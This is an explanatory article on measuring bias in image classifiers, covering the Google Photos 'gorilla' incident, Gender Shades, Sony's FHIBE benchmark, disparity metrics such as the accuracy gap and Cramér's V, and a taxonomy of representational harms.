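# Accuracy gaps and representational harm in image classifiers

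## Image classifiers, social groups and two kinds of harm

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns one or more labels to an image. Photo apps use classifiers to make a library searchable, websites use them to filter uploads, and some services turn their output into picture descriptions for blind users. Because so many pictures show people, researchers audit these models for differences between social groups. They usually compare accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly, across groups such as women and men or people with lighter and darker skin. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracies. It measures unequal performance well, but it is much less clear that it measures stereotyping or exclusion.

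### The Google Photos case

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, sorted users' pictures into folders by content, such as dogs or birthday parties. In late June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, opened a folder called "gorillas" and found more than 80 photographs he had taken of a Black friend at a concert. Other press accounts say Alciné was also in the pictures. Metz (2021) writes in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that Alciné might have let one mistake pass, but not 80. He posted a screenshot on Twitter.

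Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who answered Alciné, promised longer-term work on words to be careful about in photos of people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test of Google Photos with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked those four words. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reports a smaller test with 44 images. By then searches for baboons and orangutans failed too, so the block had grown, though searches for lemurs still worked.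 Apple's app behaved in much the same way, and found "gorilla" only where the word itself appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

The block is hard to fault as damage control. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended it to The New York Times, saying that people seldom need to label a gorilla. But it also left the public unable to check whether the underlying model had improved. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, it did not name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that the model could recognise gorillas, but not whether it would still mistake a person for one.

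Similar errors have turned up since. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien described searching for "dog" on his iPhone. Along with pictures of dogs, he got a black-and-white portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman who had lived past 100. The portrait was one of many pictures of her in his library.

A comparison of accuracy between groups may well have caught the problem in 2015. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training collection held too few photographs of Black people. If they are right, the model probably made more mistakes on Black people in general, and a routine comparison before launch would have alerted Google.

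An accuracy calculation counts every wrong label as one error, whatever the label is and whoever is in the picture. Zunger tweeted, in a post reproduced by Colorlines (2015), that Google's system had until recently been "confusing white faces with dogs and seals". He gave no rates, so nobody outside Google can say how often each error happened. Suppose that in 10,000 photographs of each group the model tagged 20 Black people as gorillas and 20 white people as seals, and made no other mistakes. Accuracy would be 99.8% for both groups and the accuracy gap would be zero, even though only the gorilla label repeats an old racist insult.

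Rare errors are hard to catch in testing. If an error happens once in 100,000 photographs, a test on 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, but an app with hundreds of millions of users will produce it constantly.

Classifiers sometimes add a demeaning label to a correct one. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril compared two versions of a cartoon image, one of which had darker-skinned characters. An iPhone tagged both versions "People" but added "Animals" only to the darker-skinned one. Google's commercial labelling service did something similar with "Mammals". The test used only a few drawings, and Kayser-Bril notes that the iPhone had also tagged a white colleague's children as "Animal". Still, an auditor who checked only how reliably the phone applied "People" would have scored the two versions as equal. Counting false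 "Animals" tags by skin colour would have revealed the difference, but the auditor would have to know in advance to count that tag.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier is now almost always a neural network, which passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts such as an eye or a wheel, and the last ones to whole objects and scenes. A feature is a pattern or direction in the layers' outputs, called activations, that represents some property of the image. The network learns its features during training, without engineers writing them by hand,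 as the weights are adjusted over a great many labelled images to reduce its errors.

The last layer gives a score $z_k$ to each possible label $k$. If the model must choose exactly one label, a standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label with the highest probability wins. Here "person" and "gorilla" compete. A model that may attach several tags usually scores each tag separately and keeps all those above some threshold, so a picture can end up with both "People" and "Animals".

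The training procedure does not represent what a label means socially. In Google Research's *Improving Photo Search*, the engineers were pleased that the errors of the company's photo search "often seemed quite reasonable to people", since it confused things that look similar. By that standard, mistaking a person for another kind of great ape is a reasonable error. It is an outrage because of the history of racist comparisons between Black people and apes, which the training labels do not include.

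Auditors measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on a test set, a collection of images not used in training. They compare its output with the ground-truth labels, which are the answers treated as correct. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of images. Someone usually produced those labels by looking at the images, so that person's assumptions affect which answers count as correct.

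An ordinary classifier can only use the labels it had in training. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, gets round this by learning from pictures paired with text from the web. It has two networks: one turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers) and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own text together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so that images and texts come to share one space. To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and CLIP picks the text whose vector lies closest in direction to the image's:

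$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(t_k)\rVert},$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for image $x$ and $g(t_k)$ the vector for the text describing label $k$. This is zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training examples for the particular task. It also means that the user's list settles what the model can answer. Add "criminal" to the list and some faces may land there; leave out "wheelchair" and no picture ever will.

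Generative vision-language models, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures, take an image and a written prompt and produce text one fragment at a time. To use one as a classifier, an auditor can ask it a multiple-choice question and either read the answer or compare the probabilities that the model gives to each candidate label as the next piece of text. The auditor can also let the model describe the picture freely and then match the description to a list of labels. These methods can give different results for the same image. The model may also refuse to answer or reply with something that isn't on the list, and the auditor then has to decide whether to count a refusal as an error.

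### Learning the wrong cue

Training reinforces any link that reduces errors on the training images, including spurious correlations, which are links in the data between a label and something irrelevant to it. Metz describes an example at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was building a filter to remove pornography from social networks. The company trained the filter on images from pornography sites and harmless pictures from stock photo services. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography. Skin colour therefore helped to distinguish the two sets, and the filter was learning to identify Black people as pornographic. Deborah Raji, then 21 and working at the company, spotted the problem.

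A test set drawn from the same two piles would contain the same correlation, so the filter's overall accuracy on it could be very high. If the test set held enough harmless pictures of Black people to count, a breakdown by group would show that the filter wrongly flagged them more often than harmless pictures of white people. But the breakdown would not show why the filter made these errors. It might be using skin colour, the lighting typical of stock photography, or both, and those call for different repairs. Much of the interest in a model's internal workings comes from wanting to answer such questions.

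### Allocational and representational harm

The Clarifai filter could have hurt people in two ways. A social network that used it would have taken down ordinary photographs of Black users, denying them something other users had. It would also have treated their bodies as obscene. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named these two kinds of harm in a 2017 paper, *The Problem With Bias*, and Crawford discussed them in a keynote at the main machine-learning conference that year. An allocational harm is the unfair denial of an opportunity or resource to members of a group, as when a hiring model screens out qualified women. A representational harm damages a group's social standing through the way a system depicts its members, labels them or leaves them out.

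Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to image tagging in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. On their account, a representational harm is a harm to a group's standing, so it affects every member, including people who never used the app. The person in the photograph may well be hurt too, but that is a separate harm. The paper divides representational harms into four types, of which stereotyping and erasure (failing to recognise a group, or things bound up with its identity) matter most below. The gorilla tag belongs to a third type, demeaning. Neither the word nor the photograph is objectionable alone, but pairing them is demeaning because racists have long likened Black people to gorillas.

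To explain why tags in particular raise this second kind of harm, Katzman and colleagues contrast tagging with object recognition in a partly self-driving car. The car needs to detect every obstacle, and it may brake without showing anyone a word. A tagger selects what is worth mentioning in a picture and presents its choice to people as a search result, a folder name or a spoken description for a blind user. The tag gives them true or false information about what the picture shows and which parts of it matter. Most of the harm from a tag therefore comes from the word itself, whereas a pedestrian the car fails to detect is in danger whatever label the software used internally.

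Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, call the study of representational fairness "a relative backwater" compared with work on allocation, which has produced a set of formal criteria. They attribute this to the fact that most of the high-stakes systems people worried about allocated things such as loans and jobs, and that distribution is far easier to quantify than depiction. They also argue that accuracy is an incomplete standard for depictions of a group, even when everyone can agree on what is accurate, because a true depiction can help keep the group subordinate. Their subject is generative AI, but the argument also applies to an image tagger that correctly labels men by their jobs and women by their looks.

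### Perceived and self-reported group labels

Any comparison between groups requires knowing which group each pictured person belongs to, and photographs rarely come with that information. In most datasets, an annotator looked at the picture and chose from a short list. Crowd workers labeled race, gender and age this way for FairFace, a widely used collection of face photographs. Self-reported labels are rarer because someone has to find the people and ask them. Meta did this for age and gender when it paid participants to appear in its Casual Conversations videos. A group label in an audit therefore usually records how a stranger perceived someone, and "accuracy on women" means accuracy on people whom annotators took to be women.

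Recording how annotators perceive people makes sense when the worry is that a model treats people differently because of how they look. How they look to others is then close to the relevant variable, and their own account of their identity may be beside the point. Perception is the wrong thing to record when the model's task is to name the group itself. A gender classifier that scores 100% against annotators' labels has matched the annotators' guesses. Katzman and colleagues treat such a score as a warning sign, because nobody can determine gender from appearance without error. They also consider it wrong in itself to impose group tags on people who had no say in them. If the annotators could choose only "male" or "female", the test set records nobody as non-binary, so the audit cannot measure accuracy for non-binary people.

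## What aggregate disparity metrics compute

An aggregate disparity metric summarises in a single number how a model's results differ between groups across a whole test set. It is calculated from counts of the model's results for each group, so every photograph needs a group label. The accuracy gap is one of many such metrics. They use different parts of the same counts, so one metric can show a disparity in a model that another does not.

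### Five metrics from one table of counts

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 400 photographs of hospital staff as "doctor" or "nurse". Half show women and half show men, and the auditor knows each person's job.

| Who is in the photograph | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are doctors | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Women who are nurses | 12 | 108 | 120 |
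| Men who are doctors | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Men who are nurses | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The classifier is right about 164 of the 200 women and 172 of the 200 men, so its accuracy is 82% on women and 86% on men. If $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, the accuracy gap is

$$\max_g \mathrm{acc}_g - \min_g \mathrm{acc}_g,$$

which comes to 4 points. The gap keeps the size of the inequality and discards the level of performance, since accuracies of 42% and 46% would give the same 4 points. It also discards which group does worse and what the errors were. If there are more than two groups, every group between the best and the worst drops out of the calculation.

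Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, $\min_g \mathrm{acc}_g$, which here is 82%. It ignores all other groups, so it would still be 82% if accuracy on men were 99%. The result depends heavily on how groups are defined. Some researchers define them by both social group and correct answer, so each row of the table is a group. The lowest accuracy is then for women who are doctors, with 56 correct out of 80, and worst-group accuracy drops to 70% for the same classifier.

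The demographic parity difference compares how often each group receives a label, whether or not the label is correct. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model chose "doctor", and let $A$ be the group. The difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)\right|.$$

The classifier labels 68 of the 200 women "doctor" (34%) and 124 of the 200 men (62%), a difference of 28 points. This metric needs no ground truth, so an auditor can compute it even for a tag such as "attractive", which has no agreed right answer. However, it does not separate the classifier's mistakes from real differences between the groups in the test set. A flawless classifier would score 20 points here, because 40% of these women and 60% of these men are doctors, while one that assigned the label by coin toss would score about zero.

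Whether those 20 points are a fault depends on why the test set contains more male doctors and what the labels are for. Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that bias metrics in general rely on assumptions about how the data arose and which of its patterns a model should reproduce.

Equalised odds takes the correct answer into account. It requires two rates to be equal across groups: the true positive rate, which is the share of real doctors labelled "doctor", and the false positive rate, which is the share of nurses labelled "doctor". Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, measure departures from it by adding the two differences,

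$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)\right|,$$

where $Y=1$ means that the person really is a doctor. The true positive rates are 70% for women and 90% for men, and the false positive rates are 10% and 20%, so the sum is 30 points. A related criterion, equal opportunity, uses only the true positive rates and gives 20 points.

The separate rates show that the model misses women doctors more often than male doctors, and mistakes male nurses for doctors more often than female nurses. The sum of the absolute differences doesn't show which group has the higher rate or how high the rates are, so a coin toss satisfies equalised odds as well as a perfect classifier does. If the model has more than two labels, a calculation for "doctor" also treats every other answer alike, whether the model called a doctor a nurse or a patient.

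Cramér's V handles many labels at once. The auditor makes a table with a row for each group and a column for each predicted label, then works out how many photographs each cell would hold if labels did not depend on group. With $O_{ij}$ for the observed counts, $E_{ij}$ for the expected ones, $n$ for the number of photographs, and $r$ and $c$ for the numbers of rows and columns,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}.$$

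V runs from 0, when every group gets the same mix of labels, to 1, when label and group are as strongly associated as the table allows. Here it is 0.28. V would be useful for a model with 50 occupation labels, because 50 separate differences would be hard to interpret. But it doesn't show which labels differ or in which direction, so swapping the "doctor" and "nurse" columns leaves it unchanged. Like demographic parity, V doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so the flawless classifier would get 0.20.

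Metrics that compare predictions with labels depend on the accuracy of those labels. Jones and Glocker trained disease classifiers on medical images after relabelling a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When tested on correct labels, the models did worse on that group in datasets where group membership was easy to detect from the images. If the test labels had contained the same errors, a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would have had 100% accuracy on both groups and a gap of zero.

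### Gender Shades and its follow-up

These metrics discard information, but an auditor can compute them from a model's answers without seeing its training data or weights. This is a large practical advantage because it lets outsiders test commercial products whose makers would rather not share either.

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing test collections, so a service could score well on these collections while doing badly on darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They balanced it by gender and skin type, classifying skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists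 use.

*Gender Shades* reports overall accuracy between about 88% and 94% for the classifiers it tested, but error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A comparison by gender alone or by skin type alone would have averaged the high error rate for darker-skinned women with lower rates for other groups.

Deborah Raji, the engineer who had noticed the problem with Clarifai's filter, and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies from the first audit had released new versions and their gaps had shrunk, with error rates on darker-skinned women falling by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that naming the companies had an effect, but it isn't conclusive because, without earlier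 measurements, nobody knows how fast Amazon and Kairos were improving. Still, a subtler measurement would probably not have given the three companies such a clear target.

### Sony AI's FHIBE benchmark

Gender Shades used photographs of politicians, who had not agreed to take part, and gender labels that other people had assigned. Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025, to avoid both problems. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions. Sony AI paid the participants, who consented to the use of their pictures and can withdraw them at any time.

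Participants reported their own age, ancestry, pronouns and hairstyle, among other things, so a comparison by pronouns uses what people said about themselves. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang said the team asked for pronouns because people commonly disclose them in public, whereas questions about gender identity or sex can be more sensitive. The participants are not representative of humanity as a whole. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report that participants had to pass a short English test, and that older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented.

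The Sony team used FHIBE to test models that detect faces, verify identities, find people in a scene and estimate their poses. *FHIBE* reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, although this varied by model and task. These are ordinary performance disparities. They matter because a face detector that works less well for older people is a nuisance or a danger to them, whatever the cause of the disparity.

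The detailed annotations also helped the team find that CLIP misgendered people on the basis of hairstyle and presentation. A comparison by pronouns alone gives one error rate for people who use "she" and another for people who use "he". If the dataset also records hairstyle, the auditor can check whether the errors for people who use "she" cluster among those with short hair. In Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, Xiang says that vision-language models often associate long hair with "she" and short hair with "he".

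An auditor can learn something about which cues a model uses without inspecting its internals, provided someone has already recorded the relevant attribute. But comparing accuracy by hairstyle shows only a correlation. People with short hair may also dress differently or wear less make-up, and only a test that changes the hair and nothing else in the picture could separate these effects.

Objects and backgrounds in an image can also change the scores. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) altered both in four widely used test sets while leaving gender unchanged. Masking just 10% of the objects, or slightly blurring the background, could shift bias scores by up to 43% for versions of CLIP and up to 175% for generative models. These are the largest shifts, but they are large enough that a "gender bias" score may partly measure how a model responds to objects and backgrounds.

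The Sony team asked BLIP-2, a generative vision-language model, questions about the photographs in FHIBE and found that it disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural surroundings and with crime. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* (2025) reports that neutral questions about a person's occupation sometimes produced "sex worker", "drug dealer" or "thief", more often for certain pronoun and ancestry groups. When the prompt asked what crime the person had committed, toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The article doesn't specify which model gave which answer.

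An accuracy score could not have revealed this, because the question of what crime a paid participant in a photography project committed has no correct answer. The crime prompt is a leading question, so it measures what the model produces when pushed. The occupation prompt is closer to normal use, and I find it more worrying.

 

The finding is still an aggregate one, since the team counted toxic answers in each group and compared the rates. This is the same calculation as demographic parity, with "toxic answer" in place of "doctor". The decision to ask those questions and count those answers made the difference.

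### Worst-group accuracy and model size

Larger models usually recognise objects better. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested whether the worst-served groups benefit too, using 194 publicly available CLIP-type models. The models ranged from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

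The models were tested on three datasets. ImageNet measures general recognition across 1,000 categories. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, which the models had to sort into blond and not blond. Hair colour and gender together define four groups, and accuracy is usually lowest for blond men, who are rare in the dataset. UrbanCars has no social groups. Its composite pictures show city cars and country cars, each with a background and an extra object, such as a traffic light or a cow, that may not match the type of car. The combinations of car, background and object make eight groups, and the hardest pictures are those where neither the background nor the object matches the car.

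The models' ranking by size agreed fairly well with their ranking by ImageNet accuracy (0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). It agreed less well with their ranking by worst-group accuracy on CelebA (0.48), and hardly at all with their ranking by worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05).

Bigger models often have better training data, so the paper also includes 26 comparisons in which only size changed. The larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet on average. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average, and lower in 16 of the 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, sometimes by more than 40 points. This spread is better evidence that increasing size is an unreliable way to raise worst-group accuracy than that it lowers it.

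The amount of training data was a more consistent predictor, with agreement of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Careful data selection also seemed to help.

High overall accuracy did not guarantee high worst-group accuracy either. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. UrbanCars has only two labels, so guessing would give about 50%, and the model that scored 31.2% must have been following the misleading cues. Worst-group accuracy is good at exposing this kind of failure. However, the study covers open models that match images to text, and does not show how the much larger generative models of 2026 behave.

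### Gaps that arise by chance

Because a test set is a sample, a model will score higher on some groups than others by chance. The accuracy gap is especially sensitive to this because it is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for every group, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people in two equal groups, the expected gap is about 0.9 points even though the true gap is zero. Splitting the same people into 100 groups of 50 raises the expected gap to about 28 points.

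Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined this problem in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* for six summary measures of differences between groups, including the gap. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups, and all six measures overstated the true differences. When the groups were equal in size, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compared a gap across 40 languages with a gap across 15 age bands could therefore conclude that language was the bigger problem when the two were equally serious.

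Other metrics have the same weakness. Worst-group accuracy tends to come out too low, because taking the minimum tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is low partly by chance. Cramér's V tends to come out too high. With two groups, 50 equally common labels and 400 photographs, it would be about 0.35 even if the labels were unrelated to group.

Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the group accuracies and subtracting the part that chance would produce. For $K$ groups with measured accuracies $Y_k$, average $\bar{Y}$ and sizes $n_k$, the corrected estimate is

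$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar{Y})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}.$$

The second term is the average sampling variance, which is large when groups are small. The usual way to put a margin of error on the estimate is bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the test data. This resampling adds more chance variation, which a second correction subtracts. In simulations where all groups truly had equal accuracy, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero, while the intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

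The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census records and compared its true positive rates across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity, but the corrected ones included zero. The corrected result means that the data could not establish a difference, not that the groups fared equally.

FHIBE is vulnerable to the same problem. Its designers aimed for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, with an average of about 40 people each. Most people appear in several pictures, but six pictures of one person are less informative than pictures of six people. An auditor could merge or drop the small groups, but the audit would then no longer test those groups separately.

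### Closing a gap by levelling down

In the hospital example, a developer could remove the 4-point accuracy gap by making the classifier either right about 8 more women or wrong about 8 more men. Philosophers call the second option levelling down, where the better-off lose and nobody gains.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can first change "low risk" to "high risk" for the Black patients about whom the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to continue, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This last change makes the true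 positive rates equal, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers commonly look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness metric, and changing the answers the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group to the other group's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues still regard the metrics as a helpful warning that a system may be treating groups differently, but they object to using them as the target when choosing a model.

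In image classification, the outcome can be worse than levelling down, because every group can lose accuracy. Large neural networks classify almost all their training images correctly for every group, so there is hardly any gap to correct until they are tested on new images. Zietlow and colleagues argue that many fairness methods narrow that gap simply by making the classifier worse in general, with the best-served group losing the most accuracy.

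One study tested a range of published fairness methods on CelebA, with gender as the group, and found that they lowered accuracy on both groups compared with an unmodified classifier. Only the study's own method, which generates additional training images, raised worst-group accuracy. In one version, with 10,000 original training images and results averaged over 32 labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the equal opportunity difference also rose, from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The improvement in accuracy is tiny, but an auditor who looked only at equal opportunity would have concluded that the method made the classifier worse.

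Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by worst-group accuracy, which cannot improve unless the worst-served group does better. A simpler safeguard is to publish each group's rate alongside the gap. If a gap between 82% and 86% closes, readers can then see whether the lower rate rose to 86% or the higher rate fell to 82%.

Lowering performance for everyone is sometimes the right choice. When Google blocked the tag "gorilla", the rate of that tag fell to zero for every group, so it would satisfy equalised odds perfectly, and few users lost anything they needed. A cancer screening classifier that never flagged cancer would also satisfy equalised odds perfectly, but people would die as a result.

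## Four types of representational harm and five ways to measure them

To judge a remedy or a metric, people need to know which harm it is meant to address. Blocking the tag "gorilla" ended one harm with few drawbacks, but blocking "woman" to stop misgendering would also stop screen readers from telling blind users that a picture shows women. Katzman and colleagues found that audits of image taggers often report "bias" or "unfairness" without connecting the result to any concrete harm. Their taxonomy distinguishes four ways a tagger can lower a group's standing and one way it can harm individuals.

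### Harms to groups and to individuals

Reifying a social group means treating it as natural and fixed, although people dispute its boundaries, which change over time. A clear example is a classifier that sorts every face into male or female. Either label implies that there are two genders and that a face reveals which one a person has. A tagger that adds "woman" to some pictures and no gender tag to the rest is a borderline case, because it infers gender from looks but doesn't force everyone into a category.

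Stereotyping means applying labels that match over-generalised beliefs about a group, as when a tagger labels female doctors as nurses. Katzman and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A tagger that names social groups may link snowboards with men, and so tag a female snowboarder "man". A tagger that names jobs may link nursing with long hair, which is more common among women. In a borderline case, all the tags are correct, but the tagger tends to give men tags for their professions and women tags for their appearance, as some taggers do. Katzman and colleagues count this as stereotyping because it implies that a woman's looks matter more than her work. The pattern can only be seen by comparing tags across pictures.

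Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect, as the "gorilla" tag did. A racial slur is demeaning as a tag on any picture. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" is less clearly demeaning. Katzman and colleagues say the tag trivialises the group's traditions, but many people use "national costume" as a neutral or even proud description.

Erasure is the failure to recognise a group, or things tied to its identity. A tagger erases Muslims if it doesn't apply "person" to people wearing hijabs, and it erases Judaism if it has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Katzman and colleagues also include a picture of suffragists marching that a system tags "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are true but leave out what the women were marching for. This is a borderline case of erasure because no short list of tags can give the history behind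 a photograph.

A system harms individuals when it assigns them to a social category without their knowledge or consent, denying them the chance to identify themselves. Misgendering is an obvious example. A correct guess also counts, though less obviously, because the definition depends on consent. The label can also make a person easier to single out for surveillance or violence. Repeated across many people, such labels can contribute to all four group harms. For example, a classifier with only two gender labels also reifies gender and erases non-binary people.

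### Five families of measurement

Katzman and colleagues sort the published measures of fairness in image tagging into five kinds, each based on an assumption about how a tagger should behave. An auditor could use any of the five to look for stereotyping, including in the hypothetical classifier that labels hospital staff "doctor" or "nurse".

For incidence-based measures, the auditor lists problematic tags, images or pairings in advance and counts how often they occur, on the assumption that they are wrong wherever they appear. The auditor might check whether a tagger ever uses "girly" or "boyish". The hospital classifier would pass, since it has neither word. If the auditor instead listed the pairing of "nurse" with a woman who is a doctor, the count would be 24. Nobody can foresee every harmful pairing, so the list will miss some.

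Distribution-based measures, such as demographic parity and Cramér's V, compare how often different groups receive each tag. The usual assumption is that different mixes of tags portray groups differently, which is harmful even if every tag is correct. The hospital classifier would do badly on these measures because it labels far more of the men than of the women "doctor". Some measures rest on a weaker assumption, that a model may reproduce the differences in its training data but shouldn't exaggerate them. Others use only the training data and check whether it contains enough pictures of each group for the model to learn from.

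Performance-based measures, such as the accuracy gap, worst-group accuracy and equalised odds, are based on the assumption that a tagger should work equally well for every group. The hospital classifier has a small overall accuracy gap, but it misses female doctors more often than male ones, which is the sort of difference an auditor of stereotyping would look for.

For a perturbation-based measure, the auditor changes something in a picture and checks whether the tags change. Researchers have rephotographed people in wigs, generated artificial faces, and compared similar portraits of male and female chief executives. The assumption is that certain features, such as a person's face, should not affect certain tags, such as their occupation. For example, an auditor could lengthen a doctor's hair in a photograph and leave the stethoscope alone. Perturbation can also suggest an innocent explanation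 for a gap between groups. If the gap shrinks once the auditor removes pictures of partly hidden faces, hidden faces probably caused much of it.

Internals-based measures examine what happens inside the model and rely on the same assumptions as perturbation-based measures. A saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most affected a prediction, might show that a tagger relied on a truck when it wrongly tagged a woman "man". Another method tests whether a tagger with no gender tags has still learned features that represent gender.

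Each family of measurements can apply to more than one harm. For example, if a tagger recognises doctors more reliably when they are men, the accuracy gap is evidence of stereotyping. If it applies "human" more reliably to white people, it demeans everyone else, and if it recognises household objects better in pictures from rich countries, it erases the way other people live. Apparently perfect gender tagging is the warning sign for reifying, but it would produce no accuracy gap. An audit that reports only "a gap of 10 points" therefore leaves readers to guess which harm it has found, and Katzman and colleagues ask researchers to name the harm.

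### What makes a measurement valid

Researchers cannot observe stereotyping directly, as they can someone's height, so they have to infer it from things they can count. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, the abstract concept, and its operationalisation, the chosen way of turning it into a number. They argue that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between the two.

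One example is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had the model predict future costs. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one of these models were Black.

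A good measurement is reliable and valid. It is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher who got 6 out of 100 from an automated scoring system one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the score was not reliable. A measurement is valid to the extent that it captures the construct and is useful. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and the table shows how each applies to the accuracy gap as a measure of stereotyping.

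| Aspect of validity | Question | The accuracy gap as a measure of stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Often, since a model that stereotypes women may well make more mistakes about them |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | No, it leaves out correct tags that stereotype |
| Convergent | Does it agree with well-validated measures of the same thing? | Hard to check until such a measure exists |
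| Discriminant | Does it pick up other things by accident? | Yes, it can grow because one group's photographs are darker or blurrier |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | An auditor could check whether users complain more about models with large gaps |
| Hypothesis | Does it support sensible hypotheses about the construct? | An auditor could check whether gaps are larger for jobs with strong gender stereotypes |
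| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers may close the gap by making the model worse |

Most of these problems would disappear if the auditor claimed only to measure unequal performance. A larger test set would not fix them, because it reduces random error without changing what the number represents.

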